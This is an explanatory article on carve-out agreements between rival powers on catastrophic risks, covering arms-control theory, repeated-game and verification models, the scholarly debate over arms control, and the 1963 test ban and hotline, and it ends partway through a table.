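# Carve-Out Agreements Between Rival Powers on Catastrophic Risks

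## What a carve-out agreement is

A carve-out agreement is a narrow deal between rival states on a danger that threatens both. They intend to keep the deal whatever happens in the rest of their relationship. The best-known examples date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union restricted nuclear tests, opened a direct line between their capitals and set rules for their warships while arming against each other. Most such deals concern catastrophic risks, which are dangers of mass death or lasting collapse across many countries. A catastrophic risk is existential if it could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

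Relations between the United States and China in November 2026 showed the same mix of rivalry and cooperation. On 19 November a US rule came into force that extends limits on advanced AI chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. On 20 November the head of that same Treasury, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Can two governments that distrust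 each other separate a subject like this from their rivalry, and keep it separate when relations worsen?

### Three features

The nearest established term is arms control, which Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, use for any agreement in which states accept rules about their current or future armed forces or weapons. The two ideas only partly overlap, because friendly states can also agree to control arms, and rivals can cooperate on threats that aren't weapons, such as a disease. A carve-out agreement has three defining features.

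A carve-out agreement covers a specific weapon, place, practice or disease and does not address the rest of the parties' rivalry. This narrow scope gives them less to negotiate and verify, and it lets leaders tell critics at home that they have made no broader concessions. However, the parties can shift their competition to whatever the agreement leaves out.

Both sides share the danger, though not necessarily equally. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis says the "fundamental postulate" of arms control is that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common. He points out that this was a strong claim when strategists first made it. Even committed cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about something, but the strategists argued that the two had common interests in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

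Finally, the parties intend the agreement to survive their disputes over other issues. A deal that collapses in the first crisis may still have been a carve-out, because this feature requires only the intention. If the definition required survival, every carve-out would be durable by definition, and studying cases could not show why some last and others fail. Intention is harder to observe than scope. The best evidence is usually conduct, especially whether officials keep meeting under the agreement after their governments have broken off other talks.

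Unlike allies, the parties to a carve-out agreement do not commit to defend each other from outside attack, and they may keep their missiles pointed at each other while the agreement is in force.

Détente, the general easing of tension that Washington and Moscow pursued in the 1970s, is closer to a carve-out, and some carve-outs date from it, but it was a broad bargain. Gallagher recounts in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that Soviet leaders expected the two powers to accommodate each other's interests around the world, at least enough to keep regional competition from becoming a direct clash. A disappointment in any region therefore counted against the whole bargain. A carve-out does not require the rivals to accommodate each other so widely.

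Tacit restraint occurs when each side holds back because the other does, though neither has agreed to anything. Jervis cites poison gas in the Second World War, but adds that one side or the other may have held back partly because it misjudged its own interests. Such restraint can last, but nobody has said what would count as a violation, so a government that suspects one has no agreed terms to cite. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in the journal *World Politics*, treats unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as separate strategies. A carve-out falls under negotiation because it has stated terms. It does not need a signed treaty, since Larsen and Wirtz note that arms control theorists accepted informal and verbal agreements from the beginning. The Trump–Xi understanding is a borderline case because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military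 SI*, it appeared in no written statement after the talks.

### Where the idea comes from

In the fifteen years after 1945, the great powers talked mostly about disarmament and made no progress. Larsen and Wirtz blame mainly Soviet objections to the checks that Western governments thought essential. Krepon (2019), in *Heroes of Arms Control*, spreads the blame more evenly, saying that each side offered plans for complete disarmament with the steps in an order it knew the other would refuse. A common assumption behind the stalemate was that political tension had to ease before any serious agreement on weapons was possible.

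Some American advisers had doubted this early on. In the early 1950s, a State Department committee under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer anticipated much of the later theory. According to Gallagher, it proposed talks on limiting the number and type of nuclear weapons so that neither side would have to fear a sudden knock-out blow. It wanted checks good enough to catch major violations, but no more openness than the Soviet Union could tolerate.

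The fuller argument came from a group of scholars who met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960. One of them, the economist Thomas Schelling, started from the problem of surprise attack. Suppose that each side could destroy most of the other's bombers and missiles by striking first. In a crisis, a government that wants peace may still attack because it fears being attacked first. Its rival sees the preparations, reasons the same way and gets ready to strike. War can then break out even though neither side wanted it. If each side's forces could survive a first strike and still retaliate, neither would have this reason to rush. Each government therefore has some interest in the safety of the *other's* retaliatory force. Schelling concluded in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) that a country could think seriously about its own military posture and about "collaborating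 with our enemies to improve it".

Jervis notes that early writers rarely followed this reasoning to its conclusion that the United States would be safer if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy. That conclusion was awkward because the same missiles threatened Western Europe, which the United States had promised to defend.

In 1961 Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the approach in a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. They wrote that arms control should make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and make preparing for it less costly. Reducing the number of weapons was not itself an aim, and adding weapons of a safer kind could do more to make war less likely than a cut would. Schelling and Halperin thought that arms control and military strategy should have substantially the same goals. Larsen and Wirtz report that many disarmament campaigners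 regarded the pair as traitors to the cause.

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year. He described arms control as "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field", which is very close to the idea of a carve-out. Bull agreed that the superpowers could act on a common interest in avoiding nuclear war without first settling their political conflict, but he was much less confident that such cooperation would last. In passages quoted in *Hedley Bull* (Krepon 2012), he argued that no system of arms control would start or persist unless certain political conditions held, and that arms control offered no technique for "insulating a military situation" from what states might later decide to do. Fairness was one of those conditions. Gallagher, who thinks American strategists neglected Bull to their detriment,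 explains his reasoning that a state that believes the rules favour its rival will evade them when it can and overturn them when it is strong enough.

The two founding books differ on the most important feature of a carve-out, its separateness from the rivals' politics. Schelling and Halperin treated the danger as a problem that rivals could work on almost regardless of their politics. Bull thought politics would still affect that work.

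Later scholarship gives Bull a good deal of support. Jervis, writing during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, judged that the changes inside the Soviet Union had done more for the success of arms control than any intellectual ingenuity or technical breakthrough. Cameron (2020) argues that both superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system, so the search for nuclear stability alone cannot explain their negotiations. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that leaders have historically pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival at the same time, and traces all three aims in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

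Carve-outs are still possible, though all this is reason to expect less of them. A government can keep an agreement separate from a particular quarrel, but it had political reasons for signing, and if those reasons disappear, the agreement is at risk even if the shared danger remains.

### Five types

Agreements that fit the definition do quite different jobs.

| Type | What the rivals undertake | Example |
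|---|---|---|
| Limit or ban | To forgo a weapon or activity, or to stay below a ceiling | In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. |
| Communication channel | To keep a line open for emergencies | Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963. |
| Rules for encounters | To behave predictably when their forces meet | In 1972 the US and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. |
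| Technical help to a rival | To pay for, or advise on, making the rival's dangerous materials safer | From 1991 the United States helped to secure and dismantle weapons that the Soviet Union had built. |
| Joint action against a common hazard | To pool effort against a threat that neither side created | Soviet vaccine and American money and staff both went into the global campaign against smallpox. |

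Real agreements often mix types, and a limit on weapons commonly comes with a channel for complaints. The distinction still matters because the types depend on trust in very different ways. Either side can test a hotline by sending a message. If two navies agree not to aim guns at each other's ships, a captain knows at once when the other side breaks the rule. A ban on making something is far harder to check, because a cheat can do the forbidden work indoors. Technical help brings foreigners into sensitive places, so the recipient may worry more about spying than the donor does about cheating. The long life of a hotline is therefore not evidence that a ban between the same two governments would last.

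### Linkage and verification

A recurring practical problem with carve-out agreements is linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. For example, a government might refuse to sign a missile treaty until its rival withdraws troops from a third country. The opposite is compartmentalisation, in which the government signs the missile treaty and deals with the dispute over troops separately.

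There is a reasonable case for linkage. A rival that badly wants the treaty may make concessions on other issues to get it, and a government that promises never to connect the issues gives up that leverage. Signing a treaty in the middle of an invasion may also look like approval. The case against linkage is that both sides share the danger. An accidental nuclear war would kill citizens of both countries whether or not the rival had behaved well in a third country, so a government that withholds cooperation endangers itself as well as its opponent. How persuasive this is depends on how much each side believes it would suffer, so linkage is most tempting to the government that thinks it has less to fear.

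The other problem is verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Gallagher writes that in the first decade of the nuclear age, Washington insisted on proof that intrusive inspections would work before it would accept any limits. The Cambridge group proposed a more modest test, under which verification was adequate if it could deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent damage to national security.

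How much the test demands depends on the weapon. If each side has a thousand missiles, ten hidden ones change very little, and a monitoring system that misses them may still be adequate. If a small hidden stock of some other weapon could decide a war, the same test requires almost perfect detection. Time also matters. Breakout is leaving or breaking an agreement quickly enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond, and a state that would need years to build a useful arsenal poses less of a breakout threat than one that would need weeks. Schelling and Halperin also expected disputes over compliance to look more like further negotiation than like policing, with the parties arguing about what the rules meant, why one of them seemed to have broken them and how to put things right.

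States have two main tools for checking compliance. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which it uses to monitor a rival without entering its territory. They work well for large objects in the open and events that shake the ground, but are of little use for monitoring what happens inside buildings. On-site inspection fills part of that gap. One side's inspectors visit the other side's facilities under agreed rules, which typically set how many visits are allowed, how much notice the inspectors must give and what they may look at.

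Intrusive verification exposes sensitive information and facilities to foreign scrutiny, as Larsen and Smith (2024) observe in *Arms Control at a Crossroads*, and better sensors do not remove this problem. Under the transparency–security trade-off, enough openness to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack or to theft of its secrets. Gallagher reports, for example, that Chinese officials resisted American requests for more information about China's nuclear force because they feared that exact numbers or locations might tempt the United States to try a disarming first strike. A small arsenal that relies on concealment is safest when nobody can count it, so in Beijing's view, the information that would have reassured Washington would have made war more likely.

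### Five questions for each case

The agreements in the historical record differ too much for a single measure of success. The same five questions apply to all of them, however:

1. What did the agreement cover, and what did it leave out?
2. How did each side check compliance?
3. What could each side lose if the other cheated?
4. What strained the agreement?
5. How did it end or survive?

The second and third should be considered together. A state can accept weak verification if a violation would do it little harm, so an agreement that lasted for decades without inspectors may have done so because the stakes were low. The stakes vary enormously from one agreement to another, although Larsen and Smith call arms control a high-stakes gamble because it makes a state's security depend on the cooperation of a likely enemy.

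The fourth question matters because we learn almost nothing about compartmentalisation from an agreement that lasted only while relations were friendly. We learn more from cases in which something went badly wrong elsewhere, such as an invasion, the shooting-down of an aircraft, or a change of government in one capital. The parties' conduct is better evidence of an agreement's survival than its legal status, because a treaty can remain in force after its parties have stopped exchanging data or answering the telephone, and it can lapse while both sides still observe its limits.

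## Why distrustful rivals can agree, and why they seldom do

Two rivals may both build a weapon they fear, even when both would be better off without it. Game theory describes how this can happen by putting numbers on what each side could gain from its options. Nobody can measure these numbers for a real arms race, but invented ones can show which features of a rivalry help an agreement hold and which undermine it.

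### A game played over and over

Suppose two governments decide each year whether to race for a new weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because both have spent the money and neither is ahead. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If the two governments play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would get 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a government that expects its rival to keep a promise gains by breaking its own.

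Repetition changes the result, since a cheat now has something to lose. Suppose that each government holds back until it sees the other racing, and then races for ever. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here T is the temptation payoff from racing alone (5), R is the reward for joint restraint (3), and P is the punishment of joint racing (1). k is the number of rounds a government can cheat before its rival reacts. δ (delta) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government puts on the next round relative to the present one. With a δ of 0.8, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.4 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 1.92. A leader who expects to lose office soon has a low δ.

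The formula comes from comparing the value of permanent restraint with the value of cheating. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T for k rounds and P in every later round, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side of the condition is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival detects cheating after one round, restraint holds for any government whose δ is at least 0.5. If detection takes four rounds, δ must be at least about 0.84. For a government with a δ of 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15, while cheating is worth about 14.8 if it goes undetected for three rounds and 16.8 if it goes undetected for four, so one more round of delay makes cheating the better choice.

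An agreement can work without trust, but each government must believe that it would quickly catch the other breaking it and that the other fears the consequences. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane made much the same point about world politics generally in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), arguing that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time and quickly get reliable information about each other's actions.

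With some weapons, the mechanism fails completely. Suppose the cheat's head start is so valuable that the cheat still gets 3 a round after the rival finds out and begins to race. Then P is 3 for the cheat, the right-hand side equals 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough. This is the worst form of the breakout problem, because the rival's response comes too late to hurt the cheat.

### Adding a shared danger

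So far, racing has harmed a state only by wasting money or letting a rival get ahead. Now suppose the weapon also endangers both sides, perhaps because an accident with it would kill people in both countries. The table gives one government's payoffs in three versions of the game. In the middle version, the danger lowers each side's payoff by 2.5 if one side races and by 3 if both do. In the last version, it lowers each side's payoff by 3 if one races and by 6 if both do.

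| This government | Its rival | No shared danger | Costs of 2.5 and 3 | Costs of 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −2.5 | −3 |

The middle version is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. If the rival holds back, restraint now brings 3 and racing 2.5. If the rival races, restraint brings −2.5 and racing −2. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, the expected value of restraint is 5.5p − 2.5 and that of racing is 4.5p − 2. These are equal when p is 0.5, so a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

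In an assurance game, two governments that both want restraint can still race because each doubts the other. Jervis analysed this problem in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so that the other responds and both become more afraid. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who has modelled trust between states, treats trust as an estimate, much like p, of how likely the other side is to return cooperation instead of exploiting it. A state can raise its rival's estimate by making a concession that a state planning to exploit the rival would be unwilling to make.

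In the last version of the game, the danger is so great that restraint is best whatever the rival does. Restraint gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if the rival also holds back, and −3 instead of −5 if the rival races. A government in this position doesn't need a treaty to hold back, although it would still like its rival to hold back too.

All this depends on whether the governments believe in the danger. A state that does not believe in it is still playing the first game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and will race in a single round. If its rival believes in the middle version and knows that they disagree, the rival will race too, because p is then zero. Evidence that the danger is real can therefore help an agreement as much as inspectors can. Without that evidence, repetition and quick detection may still restrain the doubter, as in the first game.

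### Relative gains and hard bargaining

The payoffs above assume that each government cares only about what it gets. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also watch relative gains, meaning what they win or lose compared with a rival, because a partner may later use its larger share against them. Suppose a government values an outcome at its own payoff plus w times its lead over the rival, or minus w times its deficit. If a treaty gives one side 4 a round and the other side 2, the weaker side values it at 2 − 2w. When w exceeds 0.5, that is less than the 1 it would get if both sides raced, so it refuses the treaty even though the treaty would raise its own payoff.

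Relative gains also make an equal treaty harder to keep. A side that races alone gets 5 and leads its rival by 5, so the payoff from cheating rises from 5 to 5 + 5w. If w is 1, the δ needed for restraint rises from 0.5 to about 0.78 when detection takes one round, and from 0.84 to 0.94 when it takes four.

A shared danger does little to remove this problem because it lowers both sides' payoffs equally, so the lead from racing alone stays at 5. In the assurance game, any w above 0.1 makes racing the best reply to a restrained rival again. A government with a w of 1 would prefer restraint only if its own racing lowered each side's payoff by at least 7. Rivals who agree that a weapon is dangerous may still race for it if both care enough about being ahead.

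Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter greatly only in special conditions, above all when there are just two states and each cares intensely about the gap between them. When there are more states, two that cooperate gain relative to those that do not, while two that exhaust each other fall behind the rest. Snidal's argument works well for trade among many countries, but it is much less reassuring about a carve-out agreement between the two strongest powers.

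Bargaining is a further obstacle, because rivals who agree that some limit would help them both may still disagree about which one. Each side wants the shared benefits of a deal but also the best terms for itself, a tension that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Schelling. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) showed that the longer a deal will last, the more governments have to lose by breaking it, but the more reason they have to hold out for better terms before signing.

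Suppose each side can get 2 a round by giving way now, or hold out and get 1 a round until the other gives way and 4 a round after that. A government with a δ of 0.8 gains by holding out for up to four rounds if it expects its rival to give way then. With a δ of 0.95, it gains by holding out for up to 21. The patience that makes an agreement hold can therefore also delay it for a long time.

### The transparency–security trade-off

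Fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why rivals sign so few agreements, because a government that is keeping its word could prove it by allowing inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) tries to explain why governments so often refuse them.

In their model, state A wants state B not to acquire some new weapon. A could respond to B's arming by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself, all of which are costly, so both sides would gain from a deal in which B stays unarmed and A makes concessions in return. The first condition is that B must not find it worthwhile to cheat in secret. With the letters slightly simplified, this means that

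δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]D ≥ δλG − c

λ (lambda) is the chance that one round of secret effort produces the weapon, and c is the cost of that effort. τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than after getting caught. D is the total value that the deal saves from waste, which is also the most that A can offer B for keeping the deal. The left-hand side is this reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because A detects the effort or because the effort succeeds and B reveals the weapon to demand better terms. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating, minus the cost.

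A needs a higher level of detection if B could get the weapon quickly or would gain a large advantage from having it. Coe and Vaynman call the level A needs the "transparency requirement". Sometimes A can meet it with its own spies and satellites, so the two sides can make a "closed deal" without inspections. Otherwise, B has to allow inspections for a deal to work.

Suppose that inspectors learn only whether B is cheating. A deal is then always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because perfect monitoring would let A react to B's arming at least as well as it could without a deal. Both sides would save the costs of arming, and B would lose nothing by letting the inspectors in.

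In practice, inspectors also learn how a base is laid out, how well its soldiers are trained and where its guards stand. As B opens up, A's prospects in a war or arms race improve, and at some point A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. B will not open up beyond that point, and this limit is the security requirement. Suppose A needs a 60% chance of detecting cheating. A deal is possible if B can safely allow enough access for a 70% chance, but not if it can safely allow only enough for 50%, even though both governments would like a deal. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, with the same result.

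The severity of the trade-off depends on what the inspectors have to look at. A ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs involves a few large facilities that work slowly. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. The trade-off is also milder for a country with a free press whose relevant factories belong to civilian firms, because it has fewer secrets left for an inspector to discover.

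Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three very different rivalries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection of their numbers and guns "clearly unnecessary". By contrast, a country could turn aircraft factories and conscripts from civilian to military use at short notice, and France insisted on inspections for any limit on land and air forces. Britain resisted them, partly because they would have exposed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried about revealing this to France as well as to an enemy, because the French would then have doubted its promise to help defend them.

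Iraq's conflict with the United States after 1991 is the most striking example. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Almost all the obstruction took place at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid the weapons programmes and also guarded his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss whether particular visits would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

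Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. There is good evidence that Saddam feared inspections would endanger him, but it doesn't fully support the claim about the war. A government that had spent years trying to remove him might have kept trying even if inspectors had found no weapons.

The superpowers knew about this problem from the start. The CIA noted in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but put more American secrets at risk. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would look bad for refusing. The two sides reached agreements where satellites could do the monitoring, as with the first missile limits in 1972, or where negotiators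 found a form of inspection that revealed few secrets, as with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Gallagher and several other scholars consider domestic politics the greater obstacle. Coe and Vaynman answer that if inspections were harmless, a government could silence its sceptics by demanding as many inspections as they wanted. Their argument holds only if the sceptics object in good faith. A politician who opposes any agreement can always ask for one more inspection, and the insincere American proposals show that governments used the same tactic with foreign governments.

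The trade-off can change. Better sensors let a state see more from outside, and a neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether a state has complied. But both sides would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and free of the other's spies, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this.

### Weapons that look like something else

Almost every military technology also has a civilian use, so civilian use alone cannot explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) separates two questions that people usually conflate when they call a technology "dual use".

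One factor is how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military version from its civilian one. This depends on their size and shape, whether they are developed the same way, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, a rival needs much more intrusive monitoring to detect a violation.

Inspection is also more dangerous for the side that admits the inspectors when its armed forces and economy use the technology widely. Long-range rockets have a few specialised uses, but ships have hundreds, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may learn a good deal about other military and commercial vessels.

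Vaynman and Volpe count 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. They studied how each one affected attempts at agreement and found four patterns.

| | Specialised technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Few technical barriers to a deal; long-range ballistic missiles are an example. | Deals are possible with little or no intrusive inspection, as with warships and aircraft. |
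| Military version hard to recognise | Deals need intensive inspection, which states can often accept, as with nuclear technology. | Almost no deals; examples are drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" because detecting cheating there requires close inspection, which states cannot safely allow. Their examples include the superpowers' failed attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons. A technology's position can change over time. Aircraft are in the upper row, but negotiators in the 1920s gave up on limiting them partly because bombers and airliners were still so similar.

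Vaynman and Volpe's list covers the whole range of weapons, so they can't easily be accused of choosing convenient cases. But the ratings are judgements by researchers who already knew which negotiations had failed. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately set politics aside and claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI raises a problem even before the question of access, because missile inspectors rely on physical measurements that have no accepted equivalent for AI systems.

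### Evidence from many agreements

The broadest count, in Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, lists about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Even this count overstates how often rivals strike bargains, because it includes treaties that winners imposed on losers, such as Versailles, and agreements among states on good terms. A database at the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) in Uppsala lists only 128 agreements, so the total depends a good deal on what one counts.

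Neither number is a success rate, because the article by Coe and Vaynman does not count the pairs of rivals that could have made an agreement and did not. They instead use military spending to show the scale of the problem. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. Since the trade-off obstructed negotiations in all three, they infer that it explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. But the 40% does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Spending is also a poor guide to danger, because a cheap weapon can be catastrophic.

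Tobias Risse has examined statistically whether rivalry itself makes governments less supportive of arms control. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises his results. Smaller states with a major-power rival support arms control less, because major powers can shape the terms to suit themselves. Among major powers, a rivalry with another major power increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of arms control, leaving support roughly unchanged. These results concern governments' support for arms control, which does not guarantee that they will sign an agreement.

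Even a signed treaty may change nothing. In a 2022 *PNAS* article, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaty effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those in other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve the results, which fits the repeated game, where restraint depends on a penalty for cheating.

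The finding is a good reason not to judge treaties by counting signatures, but it is weak evidence about carve-out agreements. A meta-analysis can include only treaties whose effects someone has already estimated, usually by comparing members with non-members or the same states before and after they joined. An agreement between two nuclear powers has no comparable non-members. Its main purpose may be to prevent a war, and nobody can observe whether war would have happened without it. States also choose which treaties to join, so a treaty may appear useless because its members were already behaving well, or because it attracted the states with the worst problems.

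### The sceptics and their critics

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that arms control contains a contradiction. The hostility that makes states need it also prevents them from agreeing, and states friendly enough to agree easily have no reason to do so.

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, restates this argument for present conditions in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He says the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France. It might want them with China and Russia, but he thinks those governments are building up their forces to overturn the existing order and will not limit the means of doing so. He argues that Washington has repeatedly assumed that its adversaries want stability as Americans understand it. His main historical example is the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American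 officials expected it to discourage a Soviet build-up of offensive missiles, but the largest build-up of Soviet weapons able to strike American forces came afterwards.

A second complaint is that Washington becomes so attached to the arms control process that it avoids confronting violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This comes from a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Trachtenberg is vice president. The institute has also published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), about the newest technology proposed for limits.

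Gray's paradox is too strong as a general rule. It treats hostility as the only factor in whether rivals can agree, but the games above include several others. Two governments can remain just as hostile while the danger they share grows or detection gets faster, and either change can move them from racing to restraint. Coe and Vaynman argue that with enough monitoring, even a state's desire to overturn the existing order does not matter, because its rival would catch any cheating at once. A state can also sign a treaty without valuing stability, since leaders negotiate for advantage too, and both sides may think they are getting it.

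Still, the trade-off partly restores Gray's claim, which the argument about monitoring weakened. The more a state fears attack, the more it risks by admitting its rival's inspectors. Enemies therefore need the closest monitoring, but it is also most dangerous for them. This claim is narrower than Gray's and fits the record better. Hostile states do make agreements, but mainly where they can check compliance from outside or inspect without learning much else.

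In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that rivals can reach agreements before their relations improve. They cite the 1987 missile treaty as negotiated by the superpowers in a tense period. The example is debatable because Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy.

Vaynman develops the same case further in her later book. In September 1987, with the treaty nearly complete, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. She believes such doubts can help rivals reach agreement. A government that is almost sure its rival will cheat won't sign a deal. If political upheaval in the rival's capital makes it less sure, a deal with strict monitoring becomes a risk worth taking, even if nobody concludes that the rival has reformed. On this account, the weak point in Trachtenberg's argument is his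 certainty about what Moscow and Beijing want, which a change of leadership in either capital could undo.

The two camps draw opposite lessons from Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 missile-defence treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and it also violated a later missile agreement. Egel and Vaynman point out that both agreements survived the violations, and that the superpowers concluded the 1987 treaty before settling the old disputes. Sceptics think such tolerance invites more cheating. The logic of the repeated game partly supports them, because a threat to resume the arms race deters a rival only if the rival believes it.

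But the game's only punishment is to race forever, while real governments can respond in proportion. Egel and Vaynman describe agreements with standing commissions to handle complaints, or with sanctions that return automatically, and argue that even a violated treaty may be worth keeping for the information it supplies. A single illegal radar is a reason to demand its removal, but whether it is also a reason to abandon limits on everything else depends on how much military difference the radar makes.

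Trachtenberg favours regular communication with Moscow and Beijing and would accept a revival of military contacts, although he expects them to reveal more disagreement than they resolve. He objects to binding limits on the weapons that matter most to a rival's ambitions, but this objection is much weaker when applied to a hotline.

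## The 1963 test ban and the Moscow–Washington hotline

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. Miller (2020) calls this the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone. Less than seven weeks later they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground.

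Both agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when a confrontation over Soviet missiles nearly led to nuclear war. The crisis made both governments more eager to agree, but both proposals predated it. Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had suggested to American officials in 1958 that the two governments set up a hotline, as Simon and Simon (2017) recount in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Talks on a test ban began the same year.

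### The moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while their diplomats worked on a permanent ban in Geneva. The talks made little headway after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* attributes the collapse of the talks under President Eisenhower to this incident.

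By early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume nuclear testing, and some officials suspected that the Soviet Union already had, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official record. On 30 August Moscow announced that it was resuming tests. President Kennedy ordered new underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions. A Soviet negotiator later explained that his country had resumed testing because it could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons development.

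Moscow announced this breach, so nobody needed inspectors to discover it. The weakness was the slow American response. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, almost eight months later, partly because Kennedy worried about world opinion and needed British permission to use Christmas Island in the Pacific. A side that secretly prepares to leave a moratorium can gain several months on a rival that waits.

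### Three inspections or seven

Both sides said they wanted to ban every kind of test. Underground tests were the obstacle, because their tremors could resemble small earthquakes. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that American officials believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground explosions of less than five kilotons. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The Americans therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of a fixed number of suspicious tremors each year. Western governments also feared that a ban without strict checks would set a bad precedent for later agreements, according to ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories.

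The positions below come from a chronology in Time and the leaders' own exchanges, including Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

| Date | Inspections a year sought by Washington | Inspections a year offered by Moscow |
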